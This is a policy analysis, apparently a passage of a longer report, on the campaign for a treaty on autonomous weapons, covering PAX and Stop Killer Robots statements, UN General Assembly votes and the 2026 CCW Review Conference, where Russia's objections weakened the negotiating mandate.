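PAX's two bans were at issue again in Geneva more than a year after Vienna. Roos Boer of PAX read a statement to the Group of Governmental Experts on behalf of the whole Stop Killer Robots coalition. PAX published the statement on its website and introduced it with its own call for treaty negotiations. PAX dated the text 3 September 2025, but an embedded coalition post about the speech is dated 2 September.

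The subject was one part of the "rolling text", a draft the experts were revising as discussions continued. The coalition welcomed much of it. The draft included limits on types of target, duration, geographical scope and scale, and addressed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. These are close to the obligations PAX wants in a treaty, and the coalition asked states to keep nearly all of them as a basis for negotiations.

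Its main disappointment was that recent changes had removed the idea of a general prohibition on using systems without meaningful human control. With only a list of control measures, a state might argue that it had taken reasonable precautions if a weapon met most of them, even if the user could not foresee what the weapon would attack. A general prohibition would rule out the weapon's use whatever precautions the state had taken.

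The coalition also objected that the draft now tied human control more explicitly to compliance with the laws of war. It agreed that control is necessary for compliance, but wanted the principle to also express what the international community finds ethically unacceptable. The distinction matters for weapons that might comply with existing law, such as a machine that attacks only enemy soldiers in a place without civilians.

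Boer asked for a specific prohibition on systems that target people, which the coalition called "the only ethically and legally viable response". The coalition was also "deeply concerned" about a new paragraph on real-time machine learning, in which a weapon keeps learning while in use. The paragraph would only have limited such learning in the functions that select and engage targets. The coalition worried that users could still lose their understanding of the weapon, because its behaviour might change after they decided to launch it.

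PAX has no known statement on autonomous weapons from 2026. Money may be part of the reason. Its director, Rolien Sasse, wrote in the annual report published that May that PAX would have less than half its previous resources from January 2026. The Stop Killer Robots coalition remained active, asking states in August to strengthen the experts' draft, support it as a basis for negotiations, and back a mandate for a CCW protocol at the November Review Conference (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). When the experts agreed on a text in September, campaigners again complained that it fell short on weapons designed to strike people directly, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*.

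## Whether the conferences brought a treaty closer

By the end of November 2026, nearly four years after the Costa Rica conference, states had still not opened negotiations on a treaty. CCW members had agreed only to write an instrument by 2028 and had not decided whether it would be legally binding. PAX credits the UN General Assembly with putting pressure on states to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots makes a similar claim about the conferences. UN documents show that the conferences had some influence, but much of the case for it rests on the order of events.

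### The General Assembly's resolutions

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, on 22 December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. In the preamble, states acknowledged the contribution of international and regional conferences, including those in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, and Trinidad and Tobago. They also named a summit on military AI in The Hague, which had produced only voluntary commitments. The preamble is therefore evidence that states valued meetings held outside the UN in general, but it doesn't show that the Belén Communiqué won any votes.

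The resolution's main request was a modest one, that the Secretary-General collect governments' views and report on them. Austria had initiated the resolution, as the Dutch chair of the Group of Governmental Experts recalled in a speech in Vienna that the Government of the Netherlands published. Austria also hosted the Vienna conference, so neither the conference nor the resolution need have caused the other.

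The conferences' influence is easiest to document in Secretary-General António Guterres's 2024 report, because Sierra Leone and Austria had submitted the Freetown and Vienna texts for it. According to Stop Killer Robots, Guterres used the report to repeat his call for states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026 and warned that "time is running out". He had first set that deadline in 2023, before the Vienna conference.

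The next resolution went further and set up informal consultations in New York. It received 161 votes in November 2024 in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and 166 in the full Assembly in December. The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. WZDM, an American radio station, reported that the meeting was closed to the public, although campaigners could speak. Guterres told the participants in a statement that machines with the power to kill without human control were "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant". The consultations let the roughly one-third of UN members outside the CCW take part, but they had no power to open negotiations.

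The First Committee vote hardly changed from year to year, with 164 states in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. Support might have risen if the conferences had been winning over governments. The large majority already existed at the first vote, when only three of the six conferences had taken place.

The resolutions became more demanding, however. On 29 October 2026 the committee called on CCW members to start negotiating an instrument, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Keeping the same majority for a stronger demand is a kind of progress. But the United States, which had voted for the first resolution, voted against this one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained.

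### Objections to meeting elsewhere

Some governments fear that parallel meetings will weaken the talks in Geneva. China made this complaint to the UN after Vienna. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the expert group in September 2026 that the subject should be handled in the CCW by consensus, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Any state that opposes a binding instrument has good reason to prefer a consensus forum, where it can block one.

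Robert in den Bosch, the group's Dutch chair, had the most obvious reason to worry about competition, but he welcomed the conferences. He told delegates in Vienna that he was convinced more would follow. He hoped they would "boost and stimulate" efforts to reach a framework within his own group, and he reminded delegates that the important actors took part there. He regarded the conferences as preparation for the group's work in Geneva and gave no support to replacing it.

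Later events fit his view better than the fear of damage. The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's remarks in a UN transcript of a preparatory meeting. The CCW's own members caused the paralysis it did suffer in these years. Its 2025 annual meeting skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

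The absence of the main military powers is a more serious problem. Japan argued in 2024 that rules would be effective only if they were made by consensus and every state with advanced technology took part. According to 日本時事新聞, if China, Russia, North Korea and the United States stayed out of a treaty, Japan would accept limits while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated.

Treaty supporters can reply that the CCW does not solve this problem either, since states can decline to join a protocol. The protocol on blinding lasers, one of the convention's best-known successes, had 111 parties in May 2026, fewer than the convention itself. Consensus therefore gives Russia a say over every line of a text that it may never accept as law. Consensus does make joining more likely, because a government that helped write a rule has fewer reasons to reject it. That may well be worth a weaker text to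 a state that fears its neighbours' weapons. A regional treaty with strict rules on transfers could be useful to a Caribbean state worried about gangs, even if Russia did not join.

The remaining objection is that voluntary rules are quicker. The Dutch government hosted a summit on military AI in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, a week before the Costa Rica conference. The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy there. States that endorse the declaration agree, among other things, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to test their systems and to be able to switch them off. More than 40 states had endorsed it by November 2023, faster than they could have joined an arms treaty.

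The United States was still making this argument in November 2026. In a working paper for the Review Conference, it wrote that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces used them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

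But the timetable in the same paper undermines the claim about speed. The Americans wanted a first version by the end of 2029 and a report in 2031, while supporters of a treaty proposed to draft one in a year. Ratifying a treaty would take longer, but Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the bans on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said that states can negotiate one within 15 months. Her estimate appears in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

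Voluntary commitments are also easy to abandon. The United States changed its vote between 2023 and 2026, which shows how quickly a government's position can shift when no treaty binds it. PAX wants states to accept legal duties, and neither the American declaration nor the Dutch "call to action" contains any. The voluntary texts could still be useful alongside a treaty, particularly for AI that helps soldiers choose targets but leaves the attack to them, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover.

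### The road to the 2026 Review Conference

The CCW holds a Review Conference about every five years, and campaigners treated the one in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 as the natural moment to launch negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a key opportunity in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). On 25 August the UN and the Red Cross renewed their joint appeal for a binding instrument and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). That month Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. According to its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), 66 of them are CCW members, just over half of the membership.

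The text that the experts adopted in September gave negotiators a starting point. Under it, states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit their targets, duration and area of use, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. Nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. But the Red Cross complained that the experts had only restated general principles of the laws of war and had not agreed on any specific bans. The final version omitted a widely supported ban on unpredictable weapons.

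Governments then argued about what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On 22 October, 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which drew on the Guardian. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, offered a compromise with an extra year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

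| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| **Seven states** | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| **Peru's ambassador** | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| **Adopted on 21 November** | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

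### How the negotiating mandate disappeared

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never formally adopted one. A clear majority still backed the Peruvian proposal early in the week. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the coalition's count at the halfway point.

Løvold describes how the proposal shrank after that. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its key parts in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate".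 By half past three, the phrase was gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" received less attention than the change of verb, but it is more directly relevant to the conferences. The outside texts agreed mainly on combining prohibitions with regulations, and a single delegation kept that combination out of the mandate.

Under the final decision, the experts must work by consensus on an instrument "without prejudging its nature". They must specify how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, consider measures to help states comply, and examine whether the law needs codifying or developing further. In 2028 they must also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. Russia or the United States could therefore object to that recommendation, and again when members decide whether to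 adopt a protocol. The first session under the new mandate runs from 1 to 5 March 2027.

#### Who opposed binding rules

Accounts of the final night agree that Russia was the main obstacle. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also attributes the failure to Russia. The United States opposed a binding mandate too, but diplomats told the Guardian that its delegates were looking for wording everyone could accept, while Russia was filibustering. Israel was in the group that resisted a timetable before the conference, and it voted against the October resolution, but the accounts of the final night do not mention Israel.

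The positions of some European governments are harder to establish. France and Germany were among the 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October. But Bot Mutiny, summarizing the Guardian's November report, lists both among the states that resisted being bound by new law, along with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. Both reports could be true if France and Germany wanted negotiations but hoped for a non-binding result. Even so, it would be unsafe to count them as firm supporters of a treaty. China, by contrast, reportedly said it was willing to accept a new protocol, three weeks after abstaining in New York.

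On the final day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair because several countries that are not CCW members had been excluded. According to Klare, Egypt already favoured moving the talks out of the CCW when it attended the Vienna conference.

#### A step forward or a delay

Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed the mandate as "a significant step forward" in a foreign ministry release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group that promotes international law, described the result as "pushing the can down the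 road for two more years".

Both sides have a point. Under the previous mandate, from November 2023, the experts only had to formulate a "set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, *Final report*, 2025). They now have to write the instrument, in two years instead of three. But the elements took three years to agree and still contain no specific ban, so there is little reason to expect the same procedure to produce one by 2028. The larger achievement may be that so many governments publicly asked for a treaty and now have to decide what to do without Russia's consent.

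### How much of this the conferences caused

The best evidence for defenders of the 2023–2024 conferences comes from comparing the Review Conferences of 2021 and 2026. In 2021 Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any move towards binding measures, according to The Japan Times (2021), and the experts had to continue without a specific goal. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, counted 68 states that had called for new rules. By 2026 the experts had the task of writing an instrument, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty at the Review Conference alone.

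The timing of the 2023 mandate is also consistent with outside pressure. CCW members agreed to it between 15 and 17 November, nine months after the Costa Rica conference and about two weeks after the first vote in the First Committee. In den Bosch called it "more specific and ambitious than previous mandates". States may well have strengthened the Geneva talks because they feared losing them to New York. But the mandate does not mention the conferences or the vote, so the argument depends on the dates.

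Attendance at the conferences is a poor guide to their influence. All seven governments that proposed negotiations in October 2026 had been in Costa Rica in February 2023, Brazil, Mexico and Panama as participants and the other four as observers. Russia and the United States, which were not among the seven, were observers too. By the end of 2021, before any of these conferences took place, Austria and New Zealand had already called for new law. The conferences therefore did not persuade them of the need for it, though they may have helped such governments find partners.

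Over the same five years, armed forces began to use autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and public concern about military AI grew. Either development could have led a government to support a treaty even without the conferences.

A better test would compare governments that had a regional conference with similar governments that did not. West African states met in Freetown, for example, while East African states had no meeting of their own in this series. If support for a treaty had started at a similar level in both regions and grown faster in West Africa after April 2024, the conference would be a plausible reason. The comparison would still be imperfect, because governments already interested in a treaty are more likely to organise a conference.
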